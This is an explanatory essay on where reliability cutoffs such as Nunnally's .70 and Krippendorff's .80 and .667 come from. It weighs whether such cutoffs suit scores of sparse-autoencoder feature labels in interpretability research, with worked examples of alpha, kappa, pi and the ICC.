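# Where reliability cutoffs come from, and whether they suit scores of feature labels in interpretability

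## Feature labels, raters and the idea of a reliability cutoff

A reliability cutoff is the lowest consistency score at which researchers will still use a set of ratings. Psychologists have long used cutoffs, often .70, to decide whether a test is good enough. Content analysts, who read texts and sort them into categories, use .80, or .667 for tentative conclusions, to decide whether their readers agree closely enough. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, now face the same decision. They describe pieces of a language model's internal activity in short phrases, and people or other language models rate how well each phrase fits.

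### One feature, from its texts to a verdict

Feature 10361 of Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight language model, is a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model reads words related to absence. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 passages in which the pattern appears, at strengths from weak to strong, and short descriptions of the pattern by three language models. The phrase "missing" was at the centre of what the descriptions had in common. A language model then tested the descriptions by using them to pick out the right passages and the right words within passages. It did better than chance at both.

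An expert came next, a doctoral student with three years' experience in the field. The student first read the word "missing", found few matches for it in the passages and marked the feature's descriptions as needing revision. Later in the session, the student looked more closely, saw that the passages expressed absence in other ways, with phrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict on the same descriptions to "well explained".

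That was one person on two occasions, but two people could disagree in the same way, with one stopping at the literal word and the other reading on. Kim and colleagues had three experts work independently on the same set of 16,384 features. Each expert gave a final verdict by hand on about a hundred features and used a classifier to extend the verdicts to the rest. Agreement between the experts was moderate to fairly good, with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranging from .481 to .663. They differed mainly in strictness, with one expert accepting descriptions of features in which another saw no coherent pattern.

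### Features and their labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Gemma-2-9b. A single number seldom means anything on its own, because it tends to be high in many unrelated contexts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few active directions out of many. The encoder multiplies the list by learned weights and sets every negative result to zero, which typically leaves fewer than 1% of the directions active. The decoder then adds up the active directions, each scaled by its strength, to rebuild the original list. Training rewards a close match and penalises using many directions at once. Each direction is a feature, and its strength on a given token is its activation there.

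This training does not name the features. A person or model, called the explainer, has to look at the texts on which a feature is active, work out what they share, and write a feature label, which is a short description in words of what the feature responds to. Many papers call the label an "explanation" or "interpretation". A rater is any person or model that judges labels or features. The scorer is the person or model whose judgments produce a label score, a number meant to measure how well a label describes its feature.

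*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) includes two tests of whether a model can use a label to predict a feature's activity. Guessing would score about .50 on each. The label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored .95 and .88. Another label, which begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored .68 and .56. It covers most nouns in the language, so it gives the model little help in predicting when the feature is active.

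Writing labels has become cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. Checking labels by hand is still slow. The experts in the *DECODE* study each spent about two hours on fewer than 170 judgments. Yet people want to use the labels for important tasks such as auditing a model for safety or steering its behaviour by turning a feature up or down. An auditor who searches the labels for signs of deception will miss a relevant feature if its label describes only the grammar of the sentences it appears in. Some researchers already guard against such errors. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, treated the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, as a cross-check and not as ground truth.

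### Reliability as a share of variance

Suppose a label earns .75 today and .68 tomorrow, when the scorer works from a fresh sample of texts. The usual way to think about this comes from the theory of mental tests, and it splits every score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score here is a technical notion. It is the average that the label would earn over endless repetitions of the same procedure, and it need not be the score that the label deserves. The error is whatever pushes one particular result above or below that average. By construction the errors average out to zero and have no correlation with the true scores. The variance of the observed scores across a set of labels is therefore the sum of two variances, and reliability is the share that comes from real differences between the labels:

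reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

For instance, suppose the true scores of a few hundred labels have a standard deviation of .10 and the errors have a standard deviation of .05. The true-score variance is .0100 and the error variance is .0025, so reliability is .0100 ÷ .0125, or .80. If the standard deviation of the errors rises to .10, reliability drops to .50. Reliability is also the correlation to expect between the two sets of scores if someone repeats the whole exercise under the same conditions, with errors independent of those in the first run.

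Even when reliability is .80, individual scores vary between runs. With errors of that size, a gap of .07 between two runs on the same label is ordinary. The .80 describes the procedure as applied to that whole set of labels, so an individual label has no reliability of its own.

Nobody can observe a true score directly, so researchers estimate the ratio by repeating the measurement. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same SAE features several times while changing one part of the procedure: the body of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the labels, or the wording of a label. They then divided the variance between features by the sum of the variance between and within features. The result is an intraclass correlation (ICC), one of a family of coefficients that estimate reliability this way.

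Their study also shows that what counts as error is a choice. A feature that scores well on general web text and badly on Wikipedia may simply be specialized, in which case the difference is a fact about the feature. Specialization can't explain a difference between two random draws from the same body of text, so that difference counts as error. Anyone computing a reliability coefficient has to decide beforehand which changes should not affect the scores, because the coefficient means little without that decision.

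### Agreement

Agreement is simpler than reliability. It is how often, or how closely, raters give the same judgment to the same item. The two are easy to confuse but can differ completely. If one rater scores four labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of five and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the scores are perfectly correlated and rank the labels identically, but the raters never give a label the same score. The second rater's higher scores don't matter if only the ranking is needed, for example to find the best labels. But if a label needs 4 points to pass, the first rater passes one label and the second passes two.

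*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared a person with a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on a task that involved no labels. The rater saw five passages, four in which a feature was active and one intruder, and had to find the intruder. The feature's score was the share of correct answers. Over 56 features, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of .85, so the person and the model largely agreed on which features were easier to make sense of, but the person's scores were mostly higher.

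Raters can also agree on most individual predictions while their scores correlate less strongly. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated an automated labelling and scoring exercise on a sample of 30 features, each making 450 yes-or-no predictions about whether a feature would be active. The predictions of GPT-5-mini, the model that normally did the scoring, matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and model scores was only .74. This could happen if most features received nearly the same score, so that a few mismatches accounted for much of the remaining variation. The paper takes both figures as support for using the model in place of people, but the correlation is more relevant for a user who wants to rank features.

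Even the plain percentage depends on which items are counted. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists judged which of 723 candidate features were valid (they judged the features, not the wording of any label). The model kept 286 and the psychologists, after discussion, kept 138, with 103 in common. From these counts, the two sides agreed on about 70% of the candidates, mostly by rejecting them. But the psychologists accepted little more than a third of the features that the model kept.

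### Validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly reliable. It ranks people correctly by weight and gives the same reading each time they step on. In the equation above, the two kilos are part of the true score, because averaging repeated readings doesn't remove them, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the variances. The scale falls short on validity, which is whether a score measures what its users take it to measure.

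A feature label's score can be consistently wrong, like a scale that is always off by two kilos. Paulo and colleagues found that when an explainer sees only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, it tends to write a narrow label that fits those texts and misses much of the feature's other activity. If the scorer also uses strongly activating texts, the label scores well however often the test is repeated, but the score measures only the label's fit to a small, unrepresentative part of the feature's activity. The scale is easy to correct with a standard kilogram, but features have no equivalent reference label.

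van der Ben and colleagues are explicit that they tested reliability only, which they treat as a precondition for any claim of validity. That order makes sense: scores that change with every draw of texts cannot say much about the features.

### Procedure cutoffs and label cutoffs

Researchers use the word "threshold" for two different kinds of minimum. A procedure cutoff is the minimum reliability or agreement that a scoring procedure must reach before anyone uses its results. A label cutoff is the minimum score a single label must reach to count as good.

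The Stability Check that van der Ben and colleagues propose contains a procedure cutoff. A researcher runs the scoring several times, varying, for example, the random draw of texts, and computes the ICC. The method passes if the mean ICC is at least .50. If it is lower, they advise treating all the method's scores with caution, including the high ones. A second part of the check tests whether the same features rank highest each time. Content analysis has a stricter example. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared 46 language models with a human reference coding, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance. It classed a model as reliable at .80 or above, tentative from .67 up to .80, and unreliable below .67. These classes describe the model's reliability as a coder overall, not the quality of its coding of any particular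 passage.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies cutoffs to feature labels. Its system describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the model's output, and how the two connect. A language model rates the description of the connection from 1 to 5, and the description must score at least 4 to pass. To test the description of what activates the feature, a model writes prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right and near misses that should not. At least .80 of each group must behave as predicted.

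That .80 is a proportion of prompts for one feature, whereas the .80 for humanitarian coding is a level of agreement over a whole body of judgments, so it would be a mistake to use one to justify the other. Liu and colleagues report evidence of both kinds. Two researchers rated 40 of the connection descriptions without seeing the system's scores, and the system's pass-or-fail verdicts matched theirs in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. Those percentages help in judging whether to trust the model as a rater, but not whether 4 out of 5 is the right cutoff for a description.

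A scoring procedure can be highly reliable even when nearly every label it scores is poor, and many labels can pass by luck when the procedure is unreliable. The reliability cutoff and the label cutoff still interact, because measurement error affects whether labels with true scores near the label cutoff pass. Suppose the label cutoff is .80 and the errors follow a normal curve with the standard deviation of .05 from the earlier example. A label whose true score is .78 will pass about one time in three. A more reliable procedure would pass it less often, but the higher reliability would not show whether .80 was a sensible requirement.

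Justifying a procedure cutoff for feature labels would require showing that people draw wrong conclusions in their intended use when scores fall below it, and seldom do when scores are above it. A label cutoff would need evidence linking a label's score to what happens when someone relies on that label.

The reasons given for cutoffs so far are weaker than that. Kim and colleagues set a default label cutoff of .35 on the average of several scores, each of which would be .50 for guessing. They chose it because it screened out low scorers and kept the accepted and rejected groups roughly equal in size, and they meant it as a filter before human inspection. When they classified features using only this cutoff and the system's other default thresholds, 58% of the features that their reference set classed as having no coherent pattern were labeled "well explained", although one researcher made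 the final judgments for that reference set. For the ICC, van der Ben and colleagues take their bands, with "poor" below .50 and "good" from .75, from a 2016 guideline by Terry Koo and Mae Li in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*, but they add that lower values can be acceptable depending on the application.

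## Test reliability and the .70 rule

Researchers who call a test reliable at .70 often cite Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In the second edition (1978), Nunnally gave that figure only for the early stages of research. He gave .80 for established research and .90 or more for important decisions about individual people. Measurement error affects each case differently, and two formulas show by how much.

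### Errors in one score and in an average

A school can use the same achievement test to compare two classes or to decide where to place a single pupil. Truman Kelley, a joint author of the 1923 Stanford achievement tests, discussed how to interpret such scores in his 1927 book *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*. The book soon became a classic in education, according to the obituary *Truman Lee Kelley*.

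Placing one pupil takes a more reliable test than comparing two classes. The relevant quantity is the standard error of measurement, which Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define as the standard deviation, across individuals, of observed scores minus true scores. Error accounts for a share of 1 − reliability of the variance, and taking the square root turns that share back into points on the test:

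standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of .50. The standard error is 10.6 points, so a pupil with a true score of 100 could easily get 90 or 110. But most of these errors cancel when the scores of a class of 25 are averaged, and the standard error of the average is 2.1 points. A school could therefore detect a 10-point gap between two such classes, even though the test is too noisy for placing individual pupils.

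This works only if the errors are independent. If a fire alarm interrupts the test, it lowers the whole class's scores, and averaging over the pupils does not remove the effect. The formula also gives one figure for everybody, but the error typically varies across score levels, as Lee and Harris point out. Near a pass mark it may be larger or smaller than that figure.

### Nunnally's figures

*The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) reprints much of the 1978 passage. Nunnally wrote that a satisfactory level of reliability "depends on how a measure is being used". He considered .70 or higher enough in the early stages of research, where working with tests of modest reliability saves time and energy. For basic research, which studies correlations and differences between the averages of experimental groups, .80 was adequate. In applied settings,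 a great deal can depend on one person's exact score, and Nunnally found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted". For important decisions based on such scores, he set a minimum of .90 and called .95 the desirable standard.

Nunnally supported the last figures with the standard error, which is almost a third of the standard deviation even at a reliability of .90. On the scale above, with its standard deviation of 15, the standard error is 4.7 points at .90 and 8.2 points at .70. Suppose two applicants have true scores 10 points apart and the errors follow a normal curve. The weaker applicant will score higher about one time in fifteen at a reliability of .90, and about one time in five at .70.

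For research on groups, the main cost of error is that it hides relationships. If errors are random, they blur the link between two measures and pull the observed correlation towards zero. Psychologists call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is .50 and both measures have a reliability of .70, the expected correlation is .50 × .70, or .35. Detecting a weaker correlation takes a larger sample. The table applies both formulas to Nunnally's figures, with the same reliability for both measures. The sample sizes are approximate and give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

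| Reliability | Standard error, in standard deviations | Observed correlation when the true one is .50 | People needed to detect it | Nunnally's use for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .71 | .25 | 123 | Early research, 1967 edition (lower figure) |
| .60 | .63 | .30 | 85 | Early research, 1967 edition (higher figure) |
| .70 | .55 | .35 | 62 | Early research, 1978 edition |
| .80 | .45 | .40 | 47 | Basic research |
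| .90 | .32 | .45 | 36 | Important decisions about individuals, minimum |
| .95 | .22 | .48 | 32 | Important decisions about individuals, desirable |

In all of these columns, the effects of error shrink steadily as reliability rises, with no sudden change at .70, so how much error to accept is a practical choice. A researcher with a rough new questionnaire might spend months raising its reliability from .70 to .80, or recruit 15 more people instead. For a first look at a question, recruiting is often less work, which fits Nunnally's remark about saving time and energy. An admissions office cannot make up for an unreliable test by recruiting more applicants, because testing other people does not correct the error in one applicant's score.

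People use feature labels in both ways. Someone who compares the average scores of two labelling methods over thousands of features can tolerate a lot of random error in each score. An auditor who relies on a single label is more like the admissions office, and needs that label's score to be more reliable.

In the textbook's first edition, published in 1967, Nunnally put the figure for early research at ".60 or .50", according to Lance and colleagues, who compared the three editions. He raised it to .70, the most famous of the figures, in 1978 and kept it there in the 1994 edition, which he wrote with Ira Bernstein. Lance and colleagues report no reason for the change. The rest of the passage hardly changed, and the figures for basic research and for individual decisions stayed the same. The 1994 edition added a warning against switching to a less valid measure just because it is more reliable.

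Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in one measure are uncorrelated with the errors and true scores in the other. Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, work through an example that violates this assumption. The true correlation is .50 and both measures have a reliability of .80, so the formula predicts an observed correlation of .40. The errors in the two measures correlate at .50, as can happen when people take both tests on the same occasion, and this adds .10. Small correlations between each measure's errors and the other's true scores add another .08. The observed correlation is therefore .58, which is higher than the true correlation.

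Nimon and colleagues found a similar pattern in the average SAT scores of 13 American states, taking long-run averages as the true scores. Reading had a reliability of .71 and writing .65, yet the two correlated at .90, close to the true value of .91. Spearman's correction would have raised the figure to 1.33, which is impossible for a correlation. So low reliability does not always mean that a reported relationship is an underestimate. When the errors in two measures have a common source, they may produce part or even all of the relationship.

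### From four figures to one rule

To find out how researchers used Nunnally's passage, Lance and colleagues searched 11 journals of organizational research for the years 2000 to 2004. They found 90 citations of the 1978 edition, 40 of them for the .70 cutoff. Of those 40, 26 came from basic or applied research, where Nunnally had called for at least .80. Only four came from work on developing a new scale or from an early stage of research. Two presented .70 as a general convention, and eight came from articles that cited the cutoff but still used scales below it.

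The search covers one field over five years, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Nunnally did give the number .70, but those articles left out the condition attached to it. Some also called .70 a standard for coefficient alpha, although Nunnally's passage on standards does not mention alpha or any other method of estimating reliability. Lance and colleagues concluded that a faithful citation would have given .80 in almost every case they looked at.

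The number also spread to a statistic that does not measure reliability at all. Researchers who study teams often average the members' answers to get a score for the team, and they first check that the members agree. For this they use an index called r_wg, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread to expect if the members had answered at random:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers)

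On a five-point scale, answers spread evenly across the points have a variance of 2. If five team members answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the variance is .5 and r_wg is .75, which passes a cutoff of .70. If one of the 4s becomes a 5, the variance rises to .7 and r_wg drops to .65, below the cutoff.

Lance and colleagues found 91 citations of the 1984 article in which James, Demaree and Wolf described the index. Twelve of them gave the article as the source of the .70 cutoff, which it does not mention. Others cited a 1990 paper by George, whose source was a personal communication from James on 4 February 1987, which Lance and colleagues describe as a telephone call. The only other origin they could find was a chapter that James published in 1988, which relies on .70 in its worked examples without explicitly recommending it. They found no citations of the chapter.

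George justified the cutoff by pointing out that Nunnally had given the same figure for reliability. That figure isn't relevant to r_wg, which is not a reliability coefficient, although James's early papers had called it one. An r_wg of .70 means that the answers within a team vary 70% less than random answers would, whereas reliability depends on real differences between teams. If every member of every team answers 4, r_wg is 1 in each team, but the scores don't distinguish between the teams. Critics pointed out the confusion, and in 1993 James and colleagues accepted that r_wg is an index of agreement. Researchers kept using the cutoff, even for later versions of the index. Two of those versions come out at .50 when people answer at random, so .70 on them is a much weaker result.

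### Cronbach's alpha and the length of a test

Most of the reliabilities that psychologists compare with .70 are values of Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach described in a 1951 article. Its great convenience is that people need to take the test only once. Alpha treats each item as a small measurement of the same thing and estimates reliability from how strongly the items vary together. When all the items have the same variance, it depends on just two quantities, the number of items k and the average correlation r between pairs of items:

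alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula comes from adding up variances. If each item has a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at r, the variance of the total score is k + k(k − 1)r. If the items correlate only because of something they all share, the shared part accounts for k²r of that variance. Alpha is the shared part divided by the total. The shared part grows with the square of the number of items, while the part specific to individual items grows only in proportion to that number, so a longer test has a higher alpha even if its items are no better.

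With an average correlation of .30, five items give an alpha of .68, ten give .81 and twenty give .90. The five-item version fails the .70 rule and the ten-item version passes it comfortably. Spearman and William Brown had each published the general formula for such changes in 1910:

new reliability = n × old reliability ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

Here n is the factor by which the test gets longer, and the added items have to be as good as the old ones. A ten-item test with a reliability of .70 would need about 17 items to reach .80 and about 39 to reach .90. The gain is real because a total over many items contains proportionally less random error. But a high alpha may be due to the length of the test rather than the quality of its items. The same formula describes averaging over several raters whose errors are independent.

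Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, complained that researchers in applied psychology took an alpha above .70 as adequate without considering how many items had produced it. An alpha of .80 requires an average correlation between items of .57 with three items, but only .28 with ten. With more than 20 items, a scale can pass .70 even when its items hardly correlate.

Cortina also showed that a test can have a high alpha without measuring just one thing. Suppose six items measure anxiety and six measure spelling, the items within each set correlate at .70, and the two sets are uncorrelated. Alpha for the twelve items is .85. The total score would be consistent, in that another dozen items of the same mix would rank people in much the same way, but nobody could say what a total of 40 meant, because an anxious good speller and a calm bad speller could both get it. With three unrelated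 sets of four items, alpha would still be .74. Cortina recommended checking for a single dimension with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together, before using alpha to measure how strong that dimension is.

Alpha is also a poor guide to whether people would get the same score next month. Lee and Harris give the example of an investigator who wants to know how consistently an exam would rank applicants if they took it with different questions and perhaps on another day. Alpha from a single sitting does not count the change of day as a source of error. A bad night's sleep lowers a person's scores on all the items together, which makes the items look more consistent. An investigator who used alpha would therefore probably overestimate the exam's reliability.

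Alpha is a lower bound to the reliability of a test score, a well-known result in test theory that Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) take as their starting point in *Part II* of a discussion of alpha's uses and misuses. The bound holds for the reliability of the total score under the conditions of a single sitting, if the errors in different items are uncorrelated. Alpha can still be too high for the broader question that Lee and Harris's investigator has.

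Some writers also recommend a maximum. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* lists acceptable values from .70 to .95 in the literature and mentions a recommended ceiling of .90, because a very high alpha may mean that some items reword the same question. This ceiling equals Nunnally's minimum for important decisions about individuals. A depression questionnaire could reach .90 by asking people five times whether they feel sad, which would reduce random error in the answer to that question but leave out the other symptoms. Whether .90 is too high or barely enough depends on how the test reached it and what the test is for.

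### Too many alphas at .70

A cutoff gives researchers a reason to adjust a test until its alpha is high enough. This is easy to do, since statistics programs can show what alpha would be without each item. Dropping a bad item is often sensible, but choosing the items and computing alpha on the same answers is a problem. Some items correlate well with the rest partly by luck, and keeping only the best performers favors those items. Kopalle and Lehmann simulated this procedure in *Alpha Inflation?* and found that it can raise alpha substantially. The inflation was greater in smaller samples and when the researcher kept a smaller fraction of the original items.

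Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, looked for signs of such pressure in published work. They collected alphas from three sources:

- more than 30,000 values, from a search of over 74,000 articles in the journals of the American Psychological Association;
- more than 89,000 values, from over 14,000 articles in industrial and organizational psychology;
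- more than 67,000 values, from over 60,000 measures in PsycTests, a database meant to cover every psychological measure published since 1894.

Hussey and colleagues found robust evidence of too many published alphas at .70, an excess that they say no justifiable measurement practice can explain. If nobody cared about the threshold, the number of alphas should change smoothly from just below .70 to just above it. Hussey and colleagues also examined .80 and .90, the other usual thresholds, but report a robust excess only at .70.

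They discuss two possible causes of the excess. One is what they call alpha-hacking, in which researchers adjust a scale until it passes in their own sample. The other is publication bias, in which studies with lower alphas go unpublished. A hacked alpha overstates the scale's reliability even in the sample it came from. With publication bias, each alpha may be calculated honestly, but the published ones are those that happened to come out higher. In both cases, a scale that has just reached .70 in print is likely to do worse when someone else uses it. The distribution doesn't show which values at .70 are suspect, and many of them must be genuine.

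### What can be said for a rule of thumb

The .70 rule is still used despite this criticism. *How the digital literacy level of teachers affects student well-being* calls .7 "the critical value" and reports that all its scales exceed it. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a primer for health and social researchers, says .70 has often been regarded as an acceptable threshold, but calls values of .80 to .95 preferable. Researchers keep using the rule partly out of habit, but there are also reasons to want a fixed cutoff.

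Cortina warned about the effect of test length on alpha, but insisted that the level of alpha is not meaningless, because a scale with an alpha of .80 has the same proportion of error variance whether it has three items or forty. A reader who sees .45 can conclude that more than half of the variance may be noise, even without knowing anything else about the scale.

Setting a standard before collecting data also makes it harder for a researcher who gets .55 to argue afterwards that .55 is enough. The eight articles in Lance and colleagues' search that cited .70 and then used scales below it are some evidence that the rule can aid disclosure, since readers could see the shortfall. The excess of alphas at .70 is a stronger argument against letting researchers adjust their scales after seeing the results than against having a threshold. Hussey and colleagues propose greater transparency, standardized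 protocols, and preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a way of measuring before they collect the data, and a field could adopt all of these while keeping a minimum.

These are good arguments for having a cutoff, but they would support .65 or .75 just as well as .70. The case for .70 rests on Nunnally's judgment about early research, and eleven years earlier he had put the figure at .50 or .60. Lance and colleagues declined to endorse .70 or propose another cutoff, and wrote that what counts as adequate "will always be a judgment call".

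The reliability a test needs depends on the size of the difference that matters, so judging it case by case can be better informed than citing a textbook. Cortina gives the example of the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which is reliable enough to separate a score of 750 from one of 450 but not from one of 749. Researchers can often work out the required reliability from the standard error alone. An admissions office needs a reliability of about .92 to put two applicants 10 points apart in the right order 95% of the time, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. A reliability of .70 is enough for a researcher who expects a true correlation of .50 and can recruit 62 people.

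## Agreement between coders and the .80 and .667 rule

Content analysts have their own cutoffs, with a history much like that of Nunnally's .70. They use a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of .80, or .667 for tentative conclusions. Both figures come from *Content Analysis*, a 1980 textbook by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. He also wrote that the acceptable level depends on how the researcher intends to use the data, but many people who borrowed the figures left out this condition.

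### Why a percentage is not enough

Content analysts employ people, called coders, to sort newspaper articles, television scenes or other material into categories. The analysts want to know whether different coders following the same instructions would have produced the same data. The simplest test is to give two coders the same items to sort independently, then calculate the percentage they put in the same category.

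This percentage depends on how many categories there are and how often each is used. Two coders who choose at random between two categories will agree half the time, but with four categories they will agree only a quarter of the time. William Scott complained in 1955 that percentages therefore favour coding schemes with few categories. Chance agreement also rises when one category is much more common than the rest. If two coders each put 95% of the items in the same category without looking at them, and the rest in a second category, they can expect to agree on .95² + .05², or 90.5%, of the items. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two coders who read everything and agreed on 90% would therefore have done worse than chance.

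Researchers can also count agreement in different ways. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Carletta (1996) examined four measures that dialogue researchers were using and found that they were unrelated to one another. One team had compared each of seven coders with the majority opinion of the seven. With only two categories, this guarantees at least 50% agreement, because more than half the coders are always in the majority. Another team had counted only the places where at least one coder marked a boundary between parts of a conversation, which left out every place where all the coders agreed there was no boundary.

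Percent agreement also has no useful lower end. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, note that coders can reach 0% only by disagreeing about every item, which is unlikely unless they coordinate. Since real results rarely come near zero, we can't tell how far along the scale 70% is.

### A small table worked by hand

Chance-corrected coefficients solve this by measuring from chance instead of from zero:

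coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what the coders would reach by chance. The coefficient divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. It is 1 if they agree on everything, 0 if they do no better than chance, and negative if they do worse. A coefficient of .50 means they got halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

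In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers called Meg and Owen each mark ten items with a 0 or a 1. Suppose that the items are television scenes and that 1 means violent:

| | Owen: violent | Owen: not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg: violent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meg: not violent | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

They agree on six scenes, so observed agreement is .60. For a table like this one, the coefficients differ only in how chance agreement is calculated.

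The oldest of them, S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published in 1954, assumes that every category is equally likely. Expected agreement is then .50, and S is .10 ÷ .50, or .20. If the instructions had included a third category, "unclear", that neither coder used, expected agreement would have dropped to one third and S would have doubled to .40, even though Meg's and Owen's judgments were unchanged.

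Scott's pi avoids this by estimating the categories' frequencies from the coders' pooled judgments. It assumes that both coders would draw at random from a single distribution. Meg and Owen made 20 judgments in total, and 6 of them (30%) were "violent". Expected agreement is .30² + .70² = .58, so pi is .02 ÷ .42, or .05.

Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, calculates chance agreement from each coder's own distribution of labels. Meg called 20% of the scenes violent and Owen 40%. By chance, they would both say "violent" .20 × .40 = .08 of the time and both say "not violent" .80 × .60 = .48 of the time, for an expected agreement of .56. They actually agreed on .60 of the scenes, so kappa is (.60 − .56) ÷ (1 − .56), or .09.

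Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the probability that two of the 20 judgments, drawn at random without replacement, differ. The probability of drawing one "violent" and one "not violent" is 2 × 6/20 × 14/19, or .442. Meg and Owen disagreed on .40 of the scenes, so alpha is 1 − .40 ÷ .442, or .10.

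| Coefficient | What the coders would do by chance | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Choose every category equally often | .50 | .20 |
| Scott's pi | Draw from one shared distribution | .58 | .05 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each draw from a distribution of their own | .56 | .09 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Draw from the pooled judgments, without replacement | .56 | .10 |

Meg and Owen agreed 60 percent of the time, but on the last three coefficients they did little better than chance. They agreed mainly on the non-violent scenes, which were so common that two inattentive coders would have agreed on many of them too.

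Alpha and pi usually differ less than they do here. Krippendorff (1992), in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*, shows that for two coders and unordered categories, alpha is pi with a correction for small samples. The correction comes from not returning the first slip to the hat, which makes a noticeable difference with 20 slips and almost none with 2,000. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, wrongly describes alpha in this case as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. Such mistakes are easy to make with so many coefficients in use. Hayes and Krippendorff cite a 1988 comparison of 43 of them for unordered categories alone, and *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) mostly corrects misconceptions about how the popular ones behave.

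### Whether a coder's habits belong to chance

Owen called twice as many scenes violent as Meg did. The calculation of chance agreement for kappa takes this difference between the coders into account, so kappa comes out higher than pi. If each of them had called three scenes violent and they had still agreed on six out of ten, pi would have stayed at .05 and kappa would have dropped to .05. So with the same number of agreements, kappa is higher when the coders differ more in how often they use a category.

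Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a serious defect. They argue that kappa penalizes coders for agreeing on how common the categories are, and that systematic disagreement, which is evidence of unreliability, can raise the coefficient. If the aim is to know whether other coders would reproduce the data, a difference in strictness between coders should lower the coefficient.

Artstein and Poesio accept that argument for reproducibility but see another use for kappa. They imagine an investor who consults two analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. The two will often disagree, so their advice is not very reproducible. But when both say "buy", the investor has more reason to trust the advice than if it came from two optimists, and kappa gives more credit for this kind of agreement.

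The choice between pi and kappa seldom matters much in practice. Artstein and Poesio also give an example in which two coders classify 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. The coders agree on 70, with a pi of .341 and a kappa of .348. The gap shrinks as agreement rises and as more coders take part, and in a study with 18 coders it never went beyond the third decimal place. Still, Barbara Di Eugenio and Michael Glass recommended reporting both coefficients because they can fall on different sides of the .67 cutoff. Kim and colleagues reported Cohen's kappa for the experts who judged feature descriptions, who differed mainly in strictness. Pi can never be higher than kappa on the same data, and it would have been at least slightly lower for any two experts who accepted different numbers of descriptions.

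Alpha's main advantage is that it works for more than two coders, for incomplete data and for scales. On a scale, it can count ratings that are one step apart as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are further apart. Hayes and Krippendorff give the example of five observers who read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how the coverage portrayed the challenger, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3). Not every observer rated every article. When the observers disagreed, their ratings were usually one step apart. Alpha is .76 if it takes the order of the ratings into account, and .48 if it treats the four ratings as unrelated categories.

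The first figure is above .667 and the second is well below it, although both come from the same judgments. The ordered version is the right one here, because "likely winner" is closer to "competitive" than to "sure loser". But the example shows that an alpha means little unless the reader knows how its author measured disagreement.

### Where .80 and .667 come from

Researchers can't use statistical significance to decide how much agreement is enough, because with a large enough sample even a kappa of .10 is significantly better than chance. Cohen called it trivial to know only that kappa is beyond chance, since psychologists expect much more than that from a measurement. Coders need to be close to perfect agreement, and researchers have to decide how close is enough.

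Krippendorff faced this decision in a study of television. According to the biography in Pooley's *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff*, he introduced alpha in the late 1960s while working with George Gerbner, dean of the Annenberg School at the University of Pennsylvania. Krippendorff wrote the first computer program for it in 1967, for a large content analysis. *The Television World of Violence* (Krippendorff, Brouwer and colleagues, 1969), a chapter in a government volume on violence in the mass media, has an appendix of more than 70 pages on the procedures and results of that analysis.

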